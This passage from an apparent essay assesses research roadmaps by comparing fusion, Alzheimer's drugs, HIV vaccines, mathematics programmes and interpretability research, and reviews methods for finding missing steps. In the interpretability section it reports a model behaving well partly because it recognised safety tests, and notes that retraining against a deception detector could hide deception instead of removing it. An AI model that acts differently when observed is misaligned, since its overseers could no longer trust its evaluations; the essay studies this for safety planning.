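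Patients may hardly notice a benefit of this size. Andrews and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the same scale with doctors' judgements and found that a decline became meaningful at about 1 point in people with mild impairment and 1.6 in people with mild dementia. The comparison is rough because those thresholds apply to changes in one person, and an average difference between groups could grow with longer treatment. The drugs can also cause brain swelling, which scans showed in about 13% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. The swelling usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally fatal.

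Some drugs that attack amyloid slow Alzheimer's disease modestly, so the earlier failures did not show that the approach could never help. But these successes came some thirty years after the hypothesis was proposed, and they do not establish how much of the dementia amyloid causes.

### The HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Her forecast was nearly right, since the first American trial in people began in 1987, but people often misremember it as a promise of a finished vaccine in two years. More than forty years later, there is still no licensed vaccine.

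Almost all the large trials of HIV vaccines have been disappointing. In 2003 a vaccine made from a protein on the virus's surface failed to protect people. Merck stopped a trial of a different type of vaccine in 2007, when some groups of vaccinated men had more infections than men on a placebo. That vaccine had helped monkeys to control one laboratory-made virus but did much less against a tougher one. In 2009 researchers in Thailand reported a partial success. Among some 16,000 people, 51 of those vaccinated became infected, compared with 74 on the placebo, a reduction of 31%. Scientists adapted the vaccine for South Africa, where the trial ended in 2020 with 129 infections among the vaccinated and 123 on the placebo. Johnson & Johnson's two large trials failed in 2021 and 2023.

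The procedure for testing an HIV vaccine is fully specified, but researchers have not established which immune response would protect people from the virus. With measles or polio, most patients recover and are then immune, so developers can imitate a response they know to be protective. Almost nobody clears HIV, which mutates rapidly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects. Researchers therefore have no reliable sign in the blood that a vaccine will work, and to find out they have to vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who becomes infected.

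One current approach to an HIV vaccine is to train the immune system in steps until it makes rare antibodies that block many strains. In 2022 Leggat and colleagues reported that 35 of 36 people developed the right kind of precursor cells after the first step. This is a good result for a first step, but later injections still have to get those cells to produce protective antibodies. Prevention has advanced faster by another route. In a 2024 trial, none of the 2,134 women who received twice-yearly injections of lenacapavir, an antiviral drug, became infected. A funder who cared about preventing infections would count that as progress, even though it doesn't bear on whether a vaccine is feasible.

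### Why better tests can matter more than more candidates

The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists learned to make and screen compounds far more cheaply over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that this decline occurred because companies were running more candidates through early tests that had become worse at predicting results in patients.

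Their model gives each candidate two numbers, its score in an early test and its true benefit in patients. The predictive validity of the test is the correlation between them, ρ, which is 0 if the score is useless and 1 if it ranks the candidates perfectly. Suppose that both numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a drug is good enough if its true benefit is above 3, which holds for about one candidate in 740. The chance that a candidate with score *x* is good enough is then

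P(good enough | *x*) = 1 − Φ((3 − ρ*x*) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A company that screens 1,000 candidates can expect the best to score about 3.24. If ρ is 0.5, the expected benefit of that candidate is only 1.62, because half of its high score is luck, and the chance that it is good enough is about 6%. If the company screens 10,000 candidates, the best will score about 3.85.

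| Predictive validity | Best of 1,000 candidates | Best of 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 34% |

With a poor test, screening ten times as many candidates hardly helps, because it mainly increases the number that score well by luck. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 helps more. Scannell and Bosley report that under some conditions a rise of only 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

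Companies rarely know the correlation, because measuring it requires candidates that have been through both the early test and the late trials, and they usually send only the high scorers to late trials. For a disease with no effective treatment, such as Alzheimer's in 2000, there are no successes to calibrate the test against. The model can still help a company decide what to pay for, since it shows how much the company might gain by improving a test before buying more candidates.

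*Lessons Learned from the Fate of AstraZeneca's Drug Pipeline* (Cook et al., 2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010, when managers rewarded teams for the number of drug candidates they produced. Among projects whose target had a genetic link to the disease, 73% were still active or had succeeded in phase 2, compared with 43% of the others. The company began to pursue fewer projects and to select them on five criteria: the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential.

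*Impact of a Five-Dimensional Framework on R&D Productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that the success rate from choosing a candidate to completing phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company's own staff did the analysis, without a comparison group. AstraZeneca had also changed its management and the diseases it worked on. Few drugs get through all those stages in five years, so the second figure must combine different drugs at different stages, including some the company chose before it adopted the framework.

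Evidence from outside the company supports at least one of the five criteria. *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from phase 1 to approval. So the new criteria probably helped, though perhaps not by a factor of nearly five.

### What a funder could have known

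Hindsight can distort judgements of these programmes. A funder who read ERDA's plan in 1976 could see that it named the late stages, scheduled tests for them and set dates for reviewing the tokamak. She could also see that none of the engineering stages had yet passed a definitive test, and that two decades earlier physicists had promised a reactor within ten years. It would have been reasonable to pay for the next machine and put little weight on the plan's 1998 date.

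She couldn't have known that the energy crisis would end, but she could have allowed for a change like that. The aggressive plan needed eleven successive Congresses to keep funding it. If each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all eleven would was about 57%, without counting the risk that the physics wouldn't work. By 1979 GAO was telling legislators that fusion's commercial potential was unknown and that it was too early to assume researchers had identified all the problems. It still recommended funding the work to keep the option open. Energy officials agreed that fusion was a long-term option but wanted GAO to mention the size of the possible benefit too. Both points were fair, and together they supported pursuing fusion without claiming that it would succeed.

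A funder of Alzheimer's research in 1999 should have given less weight to the mouse results. Researchers working with Elan had engineered the mice to grow plaques, and a vaccine could clear those plaques whether or not plaques cause dementia in people. By 2012 the funder had much better evidence, nearly all of it discouraging, and explanations for the failures from people who had built their careers on the idea that plaques cause dementia. Without deciding whether to believe these explanations, she could have asked which of them could be proved wrong by a trial. Nobody had yet run a large trial of a drug that removed most of the plaque from patients who definitely had it. Paying for that trial was a good decision given what people knew in 2012, and would have been even if lecanemab had failed.

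The history of vaccines was a misleading guide to HIV. In 1984 a funder could point to successful vaccines against polio, measles and, only three years earlier, hepatitis B. The 33% success rate that Wong and his co-authors later calculated for vaccines in trials would have made her too hopeful, because most of those vaccines imitate an immunity that patients acquire naturally. When the first HIV vaccine trial began in 1987, doctors still knew of no one who had recovered from AIDS. If she had asked the developers which response in a volunteer's blood would show that the vaccine was going to work, they could not have told her.

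## Choosing which past programmes to compare with

A funder would give a new HIV vaccine about a one in three chance of approval based on the record of vaccines in general, about one in ten based on the record of all drugs, and zero based on the record of HIV vaccines. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such comparison groups the reference class problem.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest possible class contains only the programme itself, whose outcome nobody knows yet. A programme can also belong to two classes that each have good statistics, even though nobody has statistics for the cases that belong to both.

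Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that nobody can escape the problem by defining probability differently. Someone who defines probability as a reasonable degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about the vaccine to base that belief on. Hájek proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. The chance of approval given that something is a vaccine and the chance given that it is an HIV vaccine are then different quantities, so they don't conflict, but the funder still has to choose which one to act on.

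An insurer can partly overcome this problem by making thousands of predictions and checking which turn out to be right. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that large numbers of predictions help, although statistics alone cannot settle the probability of a single case. The funder, however, has only one roadmap and may not learn its outcome for decades.

### The case for base rates and its limits

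In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members privately estimated that they would finish in one and a half to two and a half years, but the book took eight. After they had made their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as short as everyone else's.

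Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky recommended that forecasters start from the results of similar cases and then adjust for what is special about the new one. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure. In 2004 the British transport ministry, using his figures, advised railway planners to add 57% to their estimated costs for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The procedure suits railways because planners can compare the budget with the final cost for dozens of completed railways.

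People who forecast AI often call this approach the "outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo had once urged forecasters to use it far more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he objected that people were applying the phrase too broadly, to loose analogies, the extension of trends, and distrust of anything that sounds strange. Someone had told him that forecasters must rely on the outside view to predict the arrival of very powerful AI because it has never happened before. He thought this was exactly backwards, since past cases help most when there are many of them. By his standard, a critic who says that ambitious AI plans usually fail should be able to list the plans and explain how she chose them.

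### Three programmes in mathematics

Some programmes in mathematics with open late stages have finished, although the record of fusion might suggest that such programmes don't. In 1972, for example, Daniel Gorenstein presented a 16-step plan for listing every finite simple group and proving the list complete. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the basic components of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers.

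Gorenstein had one major result to build on, Walter Feit and John Thompson's 255-page proof in 1963 that every finite simple group, apart from the most elementary kind, has an even number of elements. Several steps of the plan had no proof yet, mathematicians had not discovered all the groups that belonged on the list, and few of Gorenstein's colleagues shared his optimism. He announced success in 1983, but the proof for one difficult family, the quasithin groups, was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing part in 2004, in about 1,200 pages.

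Richard Hamilton's programme for the Poincaré conjecture also had a known gap. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1904, a finite three-dimensional space without an edge is topologically a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Hamilton introduced an equation that smooths out a curved space, much as heat evens out in metal, and proved that it makes a certain class of spaces perfectly round. In other spaces, the smoothing could pinch part of the space until the equation broke down. Hamilton planned to cut out the pinched part and continue, but he could not rule out one shape, the "cigar", for which this would not work. Grigori Perelman ruled it out in 2002, and by 2006 other mathematicians had checked the whole proof.

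David Hilbert's programme of the 1920s could not have reached its goal. Hilbert wanted to put mathematics into a formal system and prove, by elementary reasoning, that the system would never produce a contradiction. Early results were encouraging. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is consistent, and that its rules are enough to prove or disprove every statement in it. Two years later Kurt Gödel published a proof that no consistent formal system with a fuller arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most logicians concluded that Hilbert's goal was out of reach in its original form. Presburger succeeded because leaving out multiplication removed the difficulty, much as STUDENT's restriction to algebra removed most of the ambiguity of English.

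Hilbert also asked for a procedure that would decide whether any statement follows from a set of axioms. Mathematicians would have recognised such a procedure, but they could not prove that none existed because nobody had defined "procedure" precisely. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave a definition and used it to show that none exists. This is an encouraging precedent for unformulated problems, although the answer was negative.

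All three programmes had a clearer goal than stage four of the invented roadmap. Gorenstein and Hamilton could state what a finished proof had to establish, and Hilbert's goal was precise enough for Gödel to show that it could not be met. The two programmes that succeeded also had as long as they needed. Gorenstein's took 32 years and Hamilton's more than 20, so neither would have met the eight-year deadline used earlier.

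### Remembered and forgotten programmes

Three famous cases cannot provide a success rate, because people remember programmes for how they ended. Suppose 100 programmes begin with unspecified later stages and ten succeed. If historians remember nine of the successes but only ten of the 90 failures, the success rate among remembered programmes is nine in 19, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%. A critic who collects notorious failures underestimates the rate for the same reason.

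To avoid both errors, someone has to list the programmes before anyone knows the results. The closest thing to such a list is the American register of drug trials. Since 2007 the law has required companies to register most trials after phase 1, so a failed drug stays on the record. But the register omits ideas that never reached a patient. Japanese government surveys cover technology more broadly. Since 1971 the government has asked experts when hundreds of specified technologies will arrive, and researchers have later checked which ones did. But the surveys list technologies rather than programmes, and a technology can arrive by a route that none of the original researchers were following.

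There seems to be no similar register of research roadmaps. A large funder could start one by keeping every proposal it receives, including those it rejects, and noting which stages had a method at the time. The register would take many years to become useful.

### What makes a past case comparable

If no rate is available, the funder can still ask whether a past programme faced similar conditions. Five features matter most for learning from failure and finishing in time.

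| Feature | Fusion power | New drugs | The invented roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed test of success | Yes | Mostly, though experts dispute some proxies | Partly for stages one to three, none for stage four |
| Quick feedback | No, since a large machine takes a decade or more | Partly, since a trial takes years | Yes on current models, none on superintelligent ones |
| Failures that people can observe and survive | Yes | Mostly, though trials sometimes harm volunteers | Yes on current models, perhaps not on superintelligent ones |
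| A deadline | No | Patents expire, but a late drug still helps patients | Yes, at an unknown date |
| Several independent groups | Yes, though many use tokamaks | Yes, though many pursue the same target | Yes, though many share methods |

On the first three features, stages one and two look more favourable than fusion. A team can test an idea on a small model in days, so decades of slow progress with fusion machines are a poor guide to how long these stages will take. Stage four looks less favourable than either fusion or drugs. Drug companies can tolerate a failure rate of more than 90% because they find out about most failures and can try another compound. Developers who relied on a faulty safety method for a superintelligent system might not notice the fault, or might not get another attempt. Applying the success rate of drugs or fusion to stage four would therefore make it look safer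 than it is.

The number of groups can mislead too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. If their projects depend on one technique, they may all fail together, as drugs aimed at the same target may.

### The record of mechanistic interpretability

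Stages one and two belong to a real field, mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to reverse-engineer the internal workings of AI models. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more of this work and hoped for a kind of MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. A month later Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott answered him in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that the field had produced almost nothing useful in over a decade, and they went through its methods one at a time:

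- Feature visualisation produces images that strongly activate one neuron, a single computing unit of the network. Some neurons seemed to detect one thing, such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a model's decision. The maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
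- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset.
- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a large model that handled one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed worse.
- Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

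Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that funders should spend less on the field and plan on the assumption that it will not work out.

This argument from a reference class is only as strong as the choice of what belongs in the class. Saliency maps show which inputs matter but don't reverse-engineer anything, so their failure is weak evidence about methods that do. The list is also a selection of disappointments. Even if the funder accepts all five as fair failures, Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives the next method a 1 in 7 chance of working. The chance that at least one of the next five works is 5/11, or about 45%. If she had initially expected about one method in ten to work, those figures could be about 7% and 26%. Five failures are a reason for caution, but too few to show that a programme is finished.

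These calculations treat the failures as unrelated bad luck. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the methods all failed because neural networks are too complex for a short explanation. A frontier model's adjustable numbers fill terabytes. Any explanation a person could grasp would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If they are right, similar methods will keep failing. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

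In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replied to sceptics in general by pointing out that people had once dismissed neural networks, number theory and information theory as irrelevant. These fields are remembered because they succeeded, and a list of dismissed fields that stayed irrelevant would be much longer. His better argument is that people built neural networks and can examine every part of them, which should make them easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He conceded that he had no success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, the company found and fixed the problem without, as far as the public knows, looking inside the model.

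### A change of direction at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In December, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Instead, it would work on problems that might matter within about ten years and measure its progress on proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden goal planted in a model by other researchers.

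The team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. It reduced the error with which they reproduced a model's activity, but nobody knew how low that error had to be for any practical purpose. The team learned more by testing its prediction that detectors built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

Google DeepMind gives an example of what partial understanding can do. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Interpretability was therefore useful here without the readable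 parts promised for stage two.

Nanda's team says it cannot rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and money. It calls the goal "one bet among several", which is a judgement about where the next researcher should work, not a claim that the goal is infeasible. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who had left interpretability out of a list of research priorities in 2021 called the outcome foreseeable. A forecast made that early deserves some credit. Another commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, which is true, but it is also true of the many curious people whose ideas led nowhere.

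### Readable neurons in 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged part of the record in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped produce the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily and turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he believes the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both.

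Cammarata estimates that in one open language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, in a different model and by a different standard. He acknowledges that his new figure depends on what counts as one job, but it suggests that poor tools caused some of the early failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott had cited neurons with several unrelated triggers as evidence against the field, and that evidence now looks weaker.

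Other researchers have supported the main finding. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two things that look unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

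Researchers can understand individual neurons without understanding the whole model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep active to hold the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts, who had defended the field a year earlier, thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

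The new results should raise the funder's estimates for stages one and two, but they bear less on stage three. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a result similar to the 2025 complaint about sparse autoencoders. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, and they helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Retraining a model until it stops setting off a deception detector could likewise hide the deception instead of removing it.

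## Methods for finding missing steps

The funder knows of three hidden steps in the invented roadmap only because a colleague happened to think of them, and she doesn't know how many more there are. Psychologists and engineers have tested several systematic ways to look for missing steps. Most help a little, and some help mainly by making people less confident.

### What people overlook in a list

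In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 about cars that won't start. They showed one group of students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches. The researchers warned all three groups that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

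If people noticed what was missing, they would add its share to "all other problems". The 93 students with the full tree gave 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given about 46.8% to other problems, but they gave only 14%.

| Who saw the tree | Branches removed | Share due to "other" | Share people gave it |
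|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience and still made up less than half of the difference. There were only 29 of them, so the figures are rough. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened tree but did not fully adjust for it.

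Edward Hirt and John Castellan proposed a more charitable explanation in 1988. A student who sees no branch for faulty ignition switches might still remember them but reclassify them under "battery". The battery's share did rise from 26% to 43% when the ignition branch was removed. But reclassification does not easily explain why, in a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

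The same thing could happen to someone who reads a roadmap with four neat stages. She may remember to allow for "anything else that could go wrong", but she will probably allow too little, so the roadmap will look safer than it would with the missing steps written in.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation. They argue that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true and its alternative B is not is

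P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is a broad description covering two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, then the support s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), and usually less. Naming the cases, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of some they had forgotten and makes the others more vivid. Suppose the funder gives "stage four fails" a support of 2 and "stage four succeeds" a support of 6, so she puts the chance of failure at 25%. If she splits failure into three cases with supports of 2, 1 and 1, the total is 4 and her estimate rises to 40%, although she has learned nothing new.

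Unpacking a stage into its parts is more reliable for finding missing steps than for estimating their probabilities, so a revised estimate isn't necessarily better. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. But unpacking also raised the estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%. Similarly, a critic who names ten ways for a roadmap to fail can make failure seem too likely, and a sceptic can lower the estimate for a chain of stages by adding more of them.

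### Unpacking a task and planning it backwards

In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested whether people estimate time better after "unpacking" a task, which means listing its parts. People who unpacked a task, such as getting ready for a date, gave longer estimates than people who considered it as a whole, and they underestimated less. In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher connects this result with support theory, on the grounds that people may underestimate partly because they have an incomplete idea of the steps.

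Later results are mixed. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, asked online workers to unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the bias. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), reviewing earlier work in *Backward planning*, report that unpacking helps less when a task has few parts, the parts are easy, or the task is far in the future. Asking for a detailed plan has sometimes made people more optimistic. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance. Unpacking may therefore do little for a roadmap's late stages, which are uncertain mostly because of what nobody knows yet and are also far in the future.

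Unpacking a plan reveals only the parts a person thinks to list. People who plan forwards from today tend to imagine a smooth story in which each step leads to the next. Project managers therefore often recommend working backwards from the goal, asking what must happen immediately before each step until the plan reaches the present.

Wiese and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experimental test of the advice to plan backward. In one experiment, 232 students planned their preparations for a dinner date. The backward planners listed 12.9 steps on average, compared with 11.8 for forward planners and 11.4 for those who could plan in any order. The backward planners also expected to be ready 31 minutes before the date, while the other groups expected to have well over 40 minutes to spare.

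Another experiment used real projects, such as renovating a bathroom, with deadlines in the next two weeks. The table covers the 125 people who had finished when the researchers contacted them again.

| Order of planning | Predicted finish, days before deadline | Actual finish, days before deadline | Excess optimism, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Forwards | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
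| Unspecified | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by making predictions more realistic, but the table only partly supports this. The backward planners predicted nearly the same finishing date as people who planned in any order, and they were more accurate mostly because they finished earlier. The difference in actual finishing dates could be due to chance, but so could part of the apparent gain in accuracy.

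Across all four experiments, planning backwards moved the predicted finish closer to the deadline by about 0.39 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect on the number of steps was smaller. The paper reports a combined effect of 0.21 standard deviations, but its table repeats the first experiment's values in the column for the fourth. With the fourth experiment's own averages, the combined effect falls to about 0.15, too small to rule out chance. Backward planning takes little effort and is probably worth trying, but these experiments do not show that it reliably finds missing steps.

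### Imagining that the project has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a different exercise, the premortem. The leader tells the team to imagine that its project has failed completely. Each member privately writes down reasons for the failure, then the members take turns reading them out, and the leader revises the plan. They write privately because people may hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan in a meeting. In one military project, a member who had said nothing until the premortem pointed out that the planning software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

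In a 2007 article, Klein wrote that imagining an event as having already occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, checked this claim against Klein's source, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People in that study gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the additional ones could all be wrong.

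Later trials have mostly measured confidence. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for dealing with an outbreak of H1N1 flu. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a large drop in confidence (0.81 standard deviations) among 53 students assessing a plan about a security breach at a university. Their second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group. Reduced confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but they can lose confidence in a plan without discovering what is wrong with it.

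A trial by David Gallop and colleagues (2016) comes closer to testing discovery. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Half the teams used ordinary brainstorming and half used a premortem. The scenario came from a real project in which the original planners had missed some serious risks. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and did better at finding the ones the real planners had missed. The trial had only about 20 teams and one scenario, but it is the best evidence that premortems find actual omissions. Such a test requires a project whose hidden problems somebody already knows.

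Premortems have two weaknesses that matter for a roadmap. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered people's confidence but led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or weather. People who did premortems also did no more than other participants to improve their results. The team behind the invented roadmap might similarly write that AI companies moved too fast or that funding ran out, and miss the possibility that their readable parts leave out whatever produces deception. A funder should ask people outside the team to do the exercise as well.

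People may also find a problem without changing the plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that each had about a year to make a computer game. The teams thought of an average of 17.8 separate reasons for failure, many of which concerned games that were too complex, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US nuclear sites, was more positive. It reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and recommended the method to other sites, although its verdict comes from people already using it.

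Experts doing a premortem can look for the kinds of problem that earlier experts overlooked, several of which Slovic and colleagues collected. Designers forget how people will behave, as at Three Mile Island, where poorly trained operators repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong with a nuclear reactor. They also miss how one part affects another. The DC-10 airliner failed on several early flights because nobody had realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Safeguards that look independent can also share a weakness. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. For stage four, experts could therefore ask who will respond to the detector's alarms, what else in the company depends on the detector, and what could disable every safeguard at once.

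### Estimating what two lists both missed

None of these exercises tells a funder when to stop looking. She can get a rough idea from two lists of steps if the people who write them work separately. Suppose one team lists 12 steps, another lists 10, and 6 steps are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it finds half of all steps, including those the first team missed, then its 10 steps are half of the total, which must be 20. The general formula is

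total = (first list × second list) / steps on both lists = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different steps out of an estimated 20, so about 4 are missing from both lists. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 8 steps in common, it would be 15 steps in total, with 1 missing. With 4 in common, it would be 30, with 12 missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

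With such short lists, the estimate is imprecise. The usual correction for small samples lowers it from 20 to about 19.4, with a standard error of about 3. The number of missing steps could easily be anything from none to nine, so the funder can't conclude that exactly four are missing. She has learned, though, that two competent teams each missed a large share of the steps the other found.

Software engineers have used this method since the early 1990s, when Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T applied it to reviews of software designs. Several inspectors read a document separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects gives an estimate of how many defects remain. Lionel Briand and colleagues (2000) tested several versions of the estimate on documents with a known number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were often much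 too low. Briand and colleagues recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

Part of the error arises because some steps are harder to find than others. Suppose two teams are looking for 20 steps, and each team has a 0.9 chance of finding any of the 10 obvious ones and a 0.2 chance of finding any of the 10 obscure ones. Each team will list about 11 steps, and about 8.5 will be on both lists. The formula estimates the total as 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14 steps. Together the teams have found about 13.5, so their combined list looks nearly complete even though about 6.5 steps are missing.

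Shared blind spots are worse, because nothing in the teams' lists can reveal them. The roadmap might require 40 steps, including 20 that people trained in interpretability never think of. If one team finds 60% of the remaining 20 and the second finds half, their lists will again contain 12 and 10 steps with 6 in common. The formula will again give 20, which is the number of steps these people can think of but only half the number the roadmap requires.

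Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same steps. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification without consulting each other, then ran the versions on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, because programmers tended to make mistakes at the same difficult points.

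A funder should therefore choose people with different training. She could ask for one list from an interpretability researcher and another from someone who has certified aircraft or investigated industrial accidents. But if one person lists only technical steps and the other only institutional ones, their lists will overlap little and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of missing steps. She can reduce this problem by asking both to cover the whole roadmap. Language models could write hundreds of lists in an afternoon, but copies of one model have the same training, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the lists were complete.

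### The semiconductor industry's red cells

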